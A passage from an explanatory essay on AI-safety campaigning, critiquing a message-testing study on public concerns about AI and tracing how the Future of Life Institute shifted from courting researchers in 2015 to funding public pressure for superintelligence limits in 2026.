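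This method forces people to choose, which is useful when many would otherwise rate everything as important. But the scores are only relative. If everyone found a message about jobs slightly more compelling than one about extinction, jobs would win every direct comparison, however small the difference. Every participant saw messages, so there was no control group, and nobody checked whether participants later signed or wrote anything. Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say about a theme, and a single unpopular message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health.

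Trippenbach and colleagues have a stake in persuasion. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to mobilise the public about AI and later signed the declaration. A third works for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the fourth for a think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. They acknowledge that they inferred their main psychological explanation, that people avoid reminders of death, from other subjects and have not tested whether it applies to AI.

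People in the focus groups cared a great deal about losing work but rarely connected it with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may therefore be a better theme than jobs for a campaign to get people to contact a politician, even though jobs scored higher.

Existential risk can come last in such a test without being unpopular. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between opposing statements, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until developers prove it safe. Many people may support a ban when asked but do nothing to bring it about. The experiments on distraction instead measured how worried people were after reading the news.

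For campaigners who care mainly about superintelligence, the test suggests starting with harms people already recognise. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for a "spillover" from these harms to catastrophic risks. For example, public anger about chatbots and suicide could lead to laws on testing before release, independent audits and legal liability. Once a regulator has the power to inspect a model for one danger, legislators can more easily extend that power to another.

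The campaigners accept that this may not happen. Politicians could respond with age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing to control a more capable system, and many supporters might be satisfied with that. This is the dilution argument applied to voters instead of researchers. The campaigners would also be recruiting people with one concern to act on another, and those people might feel misled if they found out.

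An early result of the institute's own campaigning is close to the narrow outcome. In March 2026, days after the institute released the declaration, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. Both measures may help families, and the reports could become evidence for wider regulation, but neither restrains the development of superintelligence.

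### From researchers to voters

In 2015 the organisers wanted researchers to agree to a research programme, and including near-term topics made agreeing less risky for the researchers' reputations. By 2026 the institute wanted public pressure for binding rules. It now uses concerns about children and jobs to make the subject urgent for people who have never read a paper on AI and whose professional reputations are not at stake.

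The institute also spends its money differently. It kept journalists out of the Puerto Rico meeting, but it now pays to reach as many people as it can. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, describes an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in five American states, which could cost more than all the 2015 grants together.

The AI companies' role has also changed. DeepMind's founders signed the 2015 letter, and company researchers still help write the Singapore Consensus. But no leading AI company has endorsed the declaration, whose supporters want criminal penalties for some AI executives.
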